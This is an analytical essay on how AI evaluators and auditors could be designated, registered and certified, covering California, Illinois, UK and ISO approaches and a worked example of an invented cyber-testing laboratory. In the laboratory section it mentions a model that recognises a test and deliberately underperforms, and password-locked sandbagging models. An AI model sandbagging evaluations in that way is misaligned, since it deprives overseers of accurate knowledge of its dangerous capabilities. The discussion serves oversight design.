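The EU's Code lists qualifications for evaluators, but no one in the EU accredits them. In California, by contrast, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but the law leaves the agency to decide what qualifications they need. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The two laws make California the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An Illinois law from July requires the largest developers to hire auditors every year, but it names no authority to judge whether those auditors are competent.

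### How an organisation becomes an IVO in California

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, its criteria for designation and its procedures for taking a designation away. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The expertise must extend to identifying the metrics and methods behind the assessment. Each applicant will have to submit:

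- qualifications that demonstrate its competence
- information that addresses the agency's criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
- any documents the agency needs to check the application

When the agency writes its criteria, it must at least consider whether the organisation can assess risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, whether it employs or otherwise engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", whether it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it stays independent of the company under assessment.

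The law covers independence in much more detail than skill. The criteria on conflicts and independence run to about 115 words. They let an IVO charge the company market rates but forbid any payment that depends on the result. The criterion on staff is nine words long and was not in the June draft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a committee proposed adding it in July, with wording that required enough expertise "to conduct covered audits". The final law omits those four words, so it doesn't specify what the expertise must be sufficient for.

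The agency therefore has to settle much the same questions that the EU's Code leaves open, such as whether a doctorate is enough without experience testing models, and whether an expert available only a few days a year counts.

The four criteria apply to an AI system or model "in operation", a phrase that the law does not define and that could also narrow the test of competence. If the agency took it to mean products already on sale, the agency would have little reason to ask whether an applicant can study a model during training or internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

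SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but it gives them a reason to want an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This provision doesn't require the auditor to be a designated IVO, so a company might get some legal benefit from an auditor whose competence the state has never examined.

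### How an IVO can lose its designation

The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must take account of six things:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
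- lapses in cyber security

The last of these needs careful handling. The bug in METR's transcript viewer and the faulty setup at Irregular could both count as lapses, but the faulty setup did far more harm. If the agency suspended IVOs for every lapse they disclosed, the IVOs would have an incentive not to report minor ones.

Doubts about competence will be harder to confirm, because the law does not provide for regular checks on whether an IVO's findings were right. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, but the report covers summaries of standards and methods, changes to governance and funding, and updates to the original application. An IVO that had missed serious faults all year could complete it without mentioning them. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency published its criteria at the legal deadline, no report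 would be due before 2029.

### What the register of auditors adds

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that measures how well a model can hack, without reference to any state law, probably does not have to register.

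Registration does not test competence. Auditors supply their business name, contact details, a description of their services and a list of the laws they audit against. They also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to published standards, such as those from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization, and list any relevant certifications or accreditations. Mondaq mentions no exam or minimum qualification. Someone who had never examined an AI model could probably write an acceptable procedure by following the published standards.

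AB 1405 mainly adds rules of conduct. Auditors may not take on work if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. This last rule is a fairly sensible compromise for a field with few experts, because it lets a developer's former security engineer audit its biology testing straight away.

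Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out whether an earlier auditor had seen the warning signs. The register could therefore help expose incompetent auditors, but only after harm had occurred.

### Illinois, Connecticut and the proposals in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 covers companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow a published framework for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 they must hire outsiders every year to audit their compliance with the law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies, but the law does not specify who designates them.

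The bill that the Illinois legislature passed also required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors have no such standards, though accountants have long had them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described today's AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". Each developer will choose its auditor and, at least at first, decide what "competent" means. Because the audit concerns compliance and internal controls, an accounting firm could plausibly claim to be competent even if nobody there can test a model.

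Illinois will collect better evidence than California about the people who do the work. Each audit report must list the personnel involved, describe the methods and information they used, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can get the reports, so they could check whether a team included anyone who understood the risk. California's application describes an organisation, but the staff who impressed the agency may not carry out a particular audit. To judge competence, a state would need information about both the organisation and the people who work on each audit.

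Connecticut's pilot, which became law in May 2026, lets the Department of Consumer Protection select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Kalkar and colleagues describe these bodies as "expert-led". They cite the law as HB 5222, while the trade group TechNet calls the pilot SB 5. With at most five places to fill, the department can examine each applicant thoroughly, but an equally good sixth applicant would have to wait.

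Two proposals in Congress would require assessments every six months. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, very large developers would have to use IVOs "licensed through the Department of Commerce", in the words of Kalkar and colleagues. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, the same centre would license IVOs and set their qualifications. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. If an IVO carelessly missed an obvious danger, the centre could revoke its licence, but the victims could not sue the IVO. That would weaken an ordinary incentive for professionals to take on only work they can do.

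| Measure | Who must be competent | In what | Who decides | How an auditor loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | IVOs and their staff | Assessing risks; identifying metrics and methods | Government Operations Agency | Suspension or termination, for reasons that can include doubts about competence |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody has to prove competence | Nothing tested | The agency only registers auditors | Registration does not depend on competence |
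| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Auditors of large developers | Auditing compliance with the law | No named authority; in practice, the developer | No designation to lose |
| Connecticut pilot (law) | Up to five IVOs | Assessing AI systems against state standards | Department of Consumer Protection | Kalkar and colleagues list no grounds |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Licensed IVOs | Verifying that developers reduce catastrophic risks | Department of Commerce | Kalkar and colleagues list no grounds |
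| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Licensed IVOs | The risks each IVO chooses to assess | Attorney General | Loss of independence, or obsolete methods |

Ohio's bill would license an IVO only if its methods were rigorous enough for the risks it assesses, and the state could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. An IVO could therefore lose its licence because models had changed and its tests had not, even if it had made no mistakes. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

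### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both new laws and asked experts for advice on stronger ones. The options under consideration included placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories and having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The experts were also due to advise on whether California should set standards for an adequate audit, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

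The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. Their backgrounds are in technology products, government and academic work on AI governance and alignment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

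The main recommendation on adequate audits is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Testing a finished model for a week would not meet these requirements, however skilled the testers were.

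These recommendations set conditions for an audit but provide no way to judge the auditor's competence. They would also make competence more important, because IVOs would design the tests as well as run them. Two IVOs could design tests of very different difficulty for the same standard, and agency staff would have to notice the difference.

Under the report's approach, California could revoke the licences of IVOs that no longer had enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers no longer picked their evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to be invited back. State assignment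 would relieve some of that pressure.

To assign work sensibly, officials would have to know what each IVO is good at. A single licence for everything would give them too little information, so they would need IVOs to be designated by category of work, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

The report covers only catastrophic risk. It argues that evaluating other harms will become easier once California has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risks. The state could reuse its application forms and oversight staff, but a team competent to test for cyberattacks would still need new members before it could judge whether a hiring tool discriminates.

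None of this is binding. Lawmakers can introduce bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. CalMatters reports no similar promise on licensing auditors.

### Should an agency write the criteria?

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, argued that technical requirements written into a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation". The same argument supports the loose wording of the EU's list. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, which the agency can do without a new law.

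California also had a practical reason to start with the auditors. Early versions of several bills, including the one that became its 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required independent audits, but none of those requirements became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this mainly to the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits and how to ensure that auditors are competent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the new laws are "the first step" towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

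The drawback of this approach is delay. The legal deadline is 479 days after Newsom signed SB 813, and at the recent pace each leading developer would release about four major models in that time. Newsom's order brings the date forward to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, which would leave time for about two. Until then, developers will keep choosing evaluators by their own standards.

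The agency may also lack the expertise to write good criteria. The June draft gave the job to a seven-member commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This should bring in the missing knowledge, but people whose employers may later face audits will help decide who is fit to conduct them.

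Established evaluators and accounting firms will probably benefit too. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable, and it may consult existing auditors. The law also requires "demonstrated" expertise, which an evaluator can show more easily after a contract with a developer. By May 2027, METR may have spent more than six months inside Anthropic, while a new firm with equally good staff may never have seen an unreleased model. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is open to capture by the industry because it depends on a few powerful companies and has few institutions around it.

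Fixed criteria in the statute, such as degrees and years of experience, would not necessarily have been fairer, because they would also favour established firms and be harder to correct. TechNet raised a different objection, that separate state frameworks could create conflicting best practices. OpenAI prefers a federal requirement, though it called California's laws a step in the right direction. The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would override some state AI laws if Congress passed it.

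On balance, California was right to leave the technical content to an agency, but the Legislature could have specified what kind of evidence applicants must provide. For example, it could have required measured performance on each type of risk they want to assess, with repeat tests at set intervals. Such a rule would stay current as methods changed, and new firms could meet it without a list of past clients. The agency could still introduce it, because SB 813 requires qualifications "demonstrating competence" and does not limit what those may be.

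### When an audit becomes a legal duty

Even a good test of auditors would not guarantee good audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can also make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies may test their models mainly to reassure the public, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

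They are probably both right, but about different companies. A developer that would otherwise have had no audit will learn something even from one it didn't want, while one that already gives evaluators broad access might be tempted to reduce it to what the law requires. A legal minimum therefore helps most if it requires audits thorough enough to find real problems, and Illinois's may not. Its auditors have to determine whether a company has substantially complied with the law and explain any material deviations, so a company could pass by following its own weak framework.

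Voluntary audits can be minimal too. A California company that wants an audit mainly for use in court has a reason to choose the cheapest auditor likely to give a clean report. Auditors may also do only what they must to keep their designation, especially if the agency checks their paperwork more closely than their findings.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. Neither California nor Illinois requires this. Illinois only requires developers to publish high-level summaries of audit findings, which may be too brief for another evaluator to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The Illinois Attorney General will be able to see more, but the office would need its own competent evaluators to make use of it.

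## Accrediting organisations and certifying individuals

California must align its criteria for IVOs with audit standards, which will probably come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Three of their many joint technical standards deal with competence and are easy to confuse.

Certification confirms that a person, product or management system meets stated requirements. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) gives the example of a medical laboratory accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The accreditation shows patients and regulators that the laboratory meets the relevant standards.

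### What the three standards check

| Standard | Who applies it | What an assessor checks | What a successful applicant has not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Whether the laboratory does particular tests competently, impartially and consistently | That it can do any other test |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | Whether the exam is fair and fits the job, and whether certified people stay competent | That the body could do the job itself |
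| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Whether the body's auditors can judge how a company manages its AI | That anyone there can test a model |

ISO/IEC 42006, the newest of these standards, applies to firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. When the British Standards Institution published it in July 2025, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*. UKAS is developing accreditation for the certifying firms. Their auditors need to judge whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and kept proper records, but they don't need to know how to bring out a model's hacking ability, so ISO/IEC 42006 does not qualify anyone to test a frontier model. A competent firm could certify a developer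 under ISO/IEC 42001 without any outsider having tested the developer's models.

The certificate may also be weak evidence of how well the company manages its AI. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company can meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. Customers could easily overestimate what the certificate shows. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they go on sale.

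ISO/IEC 17024 is more useful for judging individuals. A certification body that follows it first analyses the job, then sets an exam on the knowledge and skills the job requires, and later checks that certified people are still competent. The body also has to stay impartial, because an examiner that sells courses has a reason to pass its own students. The standard doesn't specify the subject of the exam, so one accredited certificate might cover AI law and another the design of hacking tests. A developer would have to read the syllabus before relying on either.

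### How a laboratory authorises its staff

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard closest to the work of AI evaluators. According to ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), it applies to laboratories of any size, and regulators and customers use it to confirm that a laboratory is competent. Accreditation covers a defined scope, usually a list of particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to measure arsenic.

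The laboratory first writes down the competence needed for "each function influencing the results", as A2LA, an American accreditation body, quotes the standard. These requirements must cover education, qualifications, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience. The laboratory then selects and trains people to meet them, supervises those people, and authorises each person for specific activities. Afterwards it must keep checking that they remain competent.

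Each step leaves a record that an assessor can inspect. *Personnel* (2022), from another accreditation body, PJLA, suggests a table showing which tasks each person is authorised to do. To monitor staff, a laboratory could check their data and reports, give them written tests, compare their results with those of colleagues or other laboratories, or have a supervisor follow up 60 days after training. The requirements also cover outsiders who could influence the results, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 resource requirements*. So a specialist who advises for one afternoon would also need authorisation, whereas the EU's Code leaves it unclear whether such a person belongs to the team.

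Tying competence to each function avoids some of the Code's other problems. Nobody would have to argue about whether a statistician's doctorate is relevant to cyberattacks, because the laboratory would list statistics as a requirement for whoever analyses the results. But the laboratory writes these requirements itself and could set them too low, so much depends on whether the assessor understands the work. Even established laboratories make mistakes with personnel, which A2LA lists among the ten areas where it most often finds breaches of the standard.

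### An invented laboratory applies for one cyber test

Suppose the five members of the invented cyber team leave the developer and open a laboratory. They apply to be accredited for one test, which measures how many of 40 hacking tasks a model with its safeguards off can complete in an isolated network. They divide the work into five functions.

| Function | Who does it | What they must do before authorisation | How the laboratory monitors them |
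|---|---|---|---|
| Building the network and tasks | Ben, the penetration tester | Show that a known solution works for all 40 tasks and that no route leads to the internet | Repeats both checks after every change |
| Elicitation | David, the elicitation specialist | Find settings that score within five points of the laboratory's best on unseen tasks | Repeats the comparison for each new kind of model |
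| Running the test | Chloe, the benchmark designer | Notice a scripted forbidden action and stop the run | Holds unannounced drills |
| Analysis | Elena, the statistician | Find errors planted in old results | Has a second person recalculate a sample |
| Approving the report | Amira, the network security researcher | Reject practice reports whose conclusions go beyond the evidence | Has an outsider review one report in five |

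Amira has never tested a language model, so the laboratory supervises her through several practice reports first. David and Elena, whose qualifications under the EU's Code were doubtful, get their authorisations by doing the work. An assessor would probably accept these arrangements.

The application runs into trouble over the method. When a laboratory uses an established standard method, it only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. When it designs its own, as this one has, it must validate it, which means gathering objective evidence that the method suits its intended use. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory do this in several ways:

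- measure something whose true value is already known
- change the conditions slightly and see whether the result holds
- study systematically what could influence the result
- compare the results with those of another validated method
- compare the results with those of other laboratories

The new laboratory can easily vary the conditions by rewording the prompts, rebuilding the network and having Chloe repeat David's tuning. Finding a known value to check its results against is much harder, because nobody sells a model with a known ability to break into companies. The password-locked models from AISI's sandbagging exercise would help a little, because the laboratory could check whether David's elicitation recovers the ability that the password unlocks. The laboratory also has no validated method to compare its own with. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are still no established criteria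 or processes for validating AI evaluation methods. Other laboratories could run the same 40 tasks, but if they all got 60%, this would show only that the test gives consistent results.

How much this matters depends on what the laboratory wants to claim. It could probably validate the narrow claim that a model completed a certain share of these tasks under these conditions. But its client wants to know whether the model could break into a well-defended company. To show that, the laboratory would need to compare several models' test scores with what those models achieved against realistic networks with active defenders, and it has no such data. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance calls for a similar check on computer models of reactors, in which engineers compare the models' predictions with experimental data.

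The assessor could therefore accredit the score but not the conclusion the client wants. Accreditation would still be useful because it would show that the laboratory runs its test carefully. But the laboratory would have to state prominently that the accreditation covers only the score, or readers might take it as official backing for a claim about real attacks.

### What the laboratory would report as uncertainty

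ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a testing laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. Suppose the model completes 24 of the 40 tasks, or 60%. Another 40 tasks of the same kind could have given a different score, and the standard error from this source is 7.7 percentage points. In the validation runs, scores also varied with a standard deviation of 6 points depending on who did the elicitation, and 3 points when Ben rebuilt the network. If these three sources are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is:

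u = √(7.7² + 6² + 3²) ≈ 10.2 points

Laboratories commonly report a margin of twice this figure, which gives a range that contains the true value about 95% of the time if the assumptions hold. The result is therefore 60%, plus or minus about 20 points. If Elena had counted only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, she would have reported a margin of about 15 points and made the test look more precise than it is.

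If the client requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more, this result doesn't establish whether the model needs them, because the interval runs from about 40% to 80%. A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must say how its decision rule accounts for uncertainty. For a dangerous ability, a cautious rule would require the safeguards unless the whole interval lay below 50%.

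The calculation does not account for errors that push every score in the same direction. If David and Chloe both missed the same useful technique, or the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, the results would all be too low but still agree. More runs would shrink the reported uncertainty without correcting the error.

Validation can also go out of date. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how much a task helps to tell leading models apart with a simple formula:

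d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the task, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the task has leaked or developers have trained for it. φ is highest when difficulty and ability match, so a fixed task loses value as models improve. If the next model completes all 40 tasks, the laboratory will need harder ones and at least a partial revalidation, perhaps only months after the first.

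### Designating evaluators while methods mature

Kalkar and colleagues expect this difficulty and propose introducing the requirements in stages. At first, a designation body would assess what it can already check: an IVO's technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality controls. It would require validated methods later, as they became available. Separate research bodies would run the validation studies, so that an IVO would not have to validate its own methods. The invented laboratory could therefore start work now, provided it disclosed that nobody had validated its test as a measure of real attacks.

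Each designation would cover only certain categories of work, so several IVOs could share an evaluation that none could do alone, or hire subcontractors. One organisation would be accountable for the whole evaluation. Administrative requirements would depend on size, so a small IVO might need only detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, while a large one would need a compliance department.

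The designation body would inspect completed evaluations rather than carry out its own. Inspectors would review a random sample, along with the evaluations that had the most serious consequences and those that had drawn credible complaints. They would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop the IVO from getting new assignments and trigger a review of its designation.

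This is a better check than a renewal form because inspectors would look at the work, but random selection alone would miss many deficient evaluations. If an IVO did 20 evaluations a year, two of them deficient, and inspectors picked four at random, they would have only about a 37% chance of picking at least one deficient evaluation. The rule about serious consequences therefore matters, because it makes inspectors look where a mistake would do the most harm. The designation body would also have to recruit inspectors from the same small pool as the IVOs.

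Kalkar and colleagues also want a certificate for individuals, with the working title "Certified Evaluation Professional". Candidates would take independent proficiency tests, and specialised versions could cover particular sectors or regions. Holders would have to renew the certificate periodically; Kalkar and colleagues cite an International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) certificate that is renewed every two years. An accredited body would issue the Certified Evaluation Professional certificate, and an IVO's designation would depend on its staff holding current certificates.

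The last condition could not apply at the start, because nobody would hold the certificate yet. If a legislature imposed it too early, either no IVO would be eligible or the first organisation to offer a certificate would effectively control who could work. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also works for one of two firms, Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights, which might benefit from a larger market for evaluation. These affiliations are a reason to look carefully at who would issue the certificates, but they do not weaken the case for inspecting finished work.

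### Three years of trying to found a profession

In December 2023, researchers and company founders launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. They planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). The association's founders included Rumman Chowdhury, formerly of Twitter, and Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI. They wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examined. Such independence would be hard to achieve while those companies were also the auditors' clients.

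Groves and colleagues report that by July 2025 the association was offering training and codes of conduct. BABL AI and ForHumanity were training and certifying auditors under their own programmes, and the IAPP had a certificate in AI governance. Yet the Kalkar paper, which Chowdhury co-wrote with three others in November 2026, found no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. These accounts are compatible if the paper means criteria that the whole field recognises. Starting a certificate is much easier than getting competitors, clients and regulators to accept it.

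For *Going pro?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. They included auditors, model evaluators, training providers and members of standards bodies. Almost all thought some form of accreditation or certification would be useful, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation.

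The interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of knowledge: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and they preferred teams of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each. Groves and colleagues add that the specialists must also be able to explain their work to each other. An engineer may not know how to turn a legal rule into a test, and a lawyer may not notice that a test measures something other than what the rule requires. Individual exams would not test whether people can work together in this way, so certifying every member would not show that the team is competent.

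Interviewees agreed much less about what the three areas mean in practice, and an examiner can't write a fair exam for a job until its practitioners agree on what it involves. They did not even agree on what counts as an audit. Some from financial services wanted to reserve the word for work with a precise regulatory meaning, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

The study is small, and several of the interviewees who praised certification work for organisations that sell it. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that the interviewees had their own incentives. The study also covers AI assurance in general, from hiring tools to chatbots, so its three areas of knowledge are only a rough guide to testing frontier models. These areas leave out virology and network security, for instance, though Groves and colleagues say that some work needs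 specialists in a particular field.

### Britain's plan to start with individuals

In September 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a roadmap to support the AI assurance profession. AI assurance is its term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, DSIT considered certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting firms. It decided to begin with individuals and left the other two as longer-term goals.

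The roadmap's reason, in a passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, is that the market is too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations". Much the same problem stopped the hypothetical laboratory. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* explains that UKAS could accredit firms, but the technical standards it would rely on are still few and narrow.

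In June 2026, the UK government launched a consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to build the AI assurance profession (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). Under DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the consortium's first-year task is to develop the profession's foundations, including a voluntary code of ethics. It is also to support a skills and competencies framework and map the information that assurance providers need from clients. A certificate would come later, probably starting with AI auditing, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

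If the consortium keeps to this timetable, Britain will have a list of skills by about June 2027 but no exam. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published under the previous government, so it is unclear how firmly the current government supports it.

Starting with people makes sense in one respect, because someone can learn statistics or experimental design before anyone has validated a particular test. But the most serious failures in the 2026 cyber evaluations involved organisations that had not decided who could stop a test or who was responsible for checking a connection, and certifying their staff would not have settled either question.

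### How many evaluators there are

More than 12,000 people in Britain work in AI assurance as a whole, according to techUK, and Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of over 500 companies, about 80 of which specialise in it. The market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. That would require growth of about 30% a year and, if output per worker stayed the same, more than 220,000 workers.

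These estimates include people who check hiring tools for bias or sell compliance software, so they are a poor guide to how many people could test a frontier model. techUK itself reports a shortage of people who combine technical, legal, ethical and sector-specific skills. The few dozen organisations that Freedman counted worldwide are a better guide, as are the groups of six people that METR and Apollo are providing. If ten developers each wanted two embedded teams of that size, they would need 120 people, which is only 1% of 12,000 but probably a large share of those who already have the relevant experience.

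Esposito and Zhang argue that the shortage is worst for the hardest work. Many people can write an easy test question, but few can write one that the best models get wrong and that has an answer others can verify. They use data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform for expert AI work, to study how much more such people earn. Their model assumes that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, so it shows the consequences of scarcity but cannot by itself prove how severe the scarcity is.

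A certificate could help a developer find competent people it has never heard of, but it does not create expertise. Training would add evaluators, and Groves and colleagues want governments to pay for some of it. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of a fund paid for by AI companies to support training, proficiency tests and new evaluators.

### Objections to certificates, and the replies

A certificate records what someone could do on the day of the exam. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, an evaluator who passed an exam on chatbots would need to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading laboratories at about two months, so each laboratory would release about a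 dozen models before a two-year certificate came up for renewal.

Groves and colleagues reply that certificates should consist of separate modules. This would work well if the modules expired at different rates. Sampling, experimental design and interpreting uncertainty change slowly, so those passes could last for years. A module on eliciting agents' abilities might need a new practical test every year, or whenever the tools changed substantially. Modules would also make it less likely that someone with a general certificate takes on a field they don't understand. But frequent exams would take scarce evaluators away from their work. Kalkar and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how often the requirements should change.

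Certificates could also keep out good people who took an unusual route into the field, as a compulsory doctorate would keep out Ben. Some experts might refuse to take part. One interviewee said many people already doing the work "don't need another certification". Groves and colleagues point out that if the best evaluators stayed away, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

An exam need not exclude Ben, though. If it had no entry requirements and asked candidates to find a broken task or recognise an unsupported conclusion, he could prove his ability more easily than he can today. Groves and colleagues also report a suggestion for separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. People without an employer to pay for the exam would still have trouble with the cost, which is a good reason for public subsidies. Regulators could also let uncertified specialists do narrow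 technical work, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, at least until enough people had passed.

Small firms face a similar barrier. One interviewee complained that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act had become so demanding that the market had largely gone to the four biggest accountancy firms. To avoid this, Kalkar and colleagues propose matching the paperwork to an IVO's size. But they also propose that evaluations be paid for only if certified people did them, so a two-person firm could lose its income if one person failed a renewal.

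The concern about shared views is harder to answer. Kalkar and colleagues warn about it, citing a 2026 analysis in which the Center for Democracy and Technology feared an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. If those evaluators wrote the exam, they could easily treat their own assumptions as basic knowledge. A candidate who thought that everyday harms deserved more attention than catastrophic ones might lose marks for it. People who shared that candidate's view could also build their assumptions into an exam. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation concentrates too much on catastrophic risk, so an exam they designed might favour a different set of opinions.

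They respond that evaluators should have to be neutral, meaning that evaluators don't let their own values decide the result in advance. They would also separate the bodies that write standards, certify people and carry out evaluations, and include people from the fields and communities that an AI system affects. These measures would help, but separate bodies can still recruit from the same circle of friends. Groves and colleagues would allow several organisations to issue certificates, which would give dissenters an alternative but also let candidates look for the easiest exam. Kalkar and colleagues admit that ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and call for more research.

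Without certificates, developers now choose evaluators largely from people they already know, which also favours a group with shared views. An exam open to anyone could reduce that group's advantage if it tested whether candidates can find faults and judge evidence. Requiring candidates to first work for an established evaluator or get a reference from one would increase the advantage.
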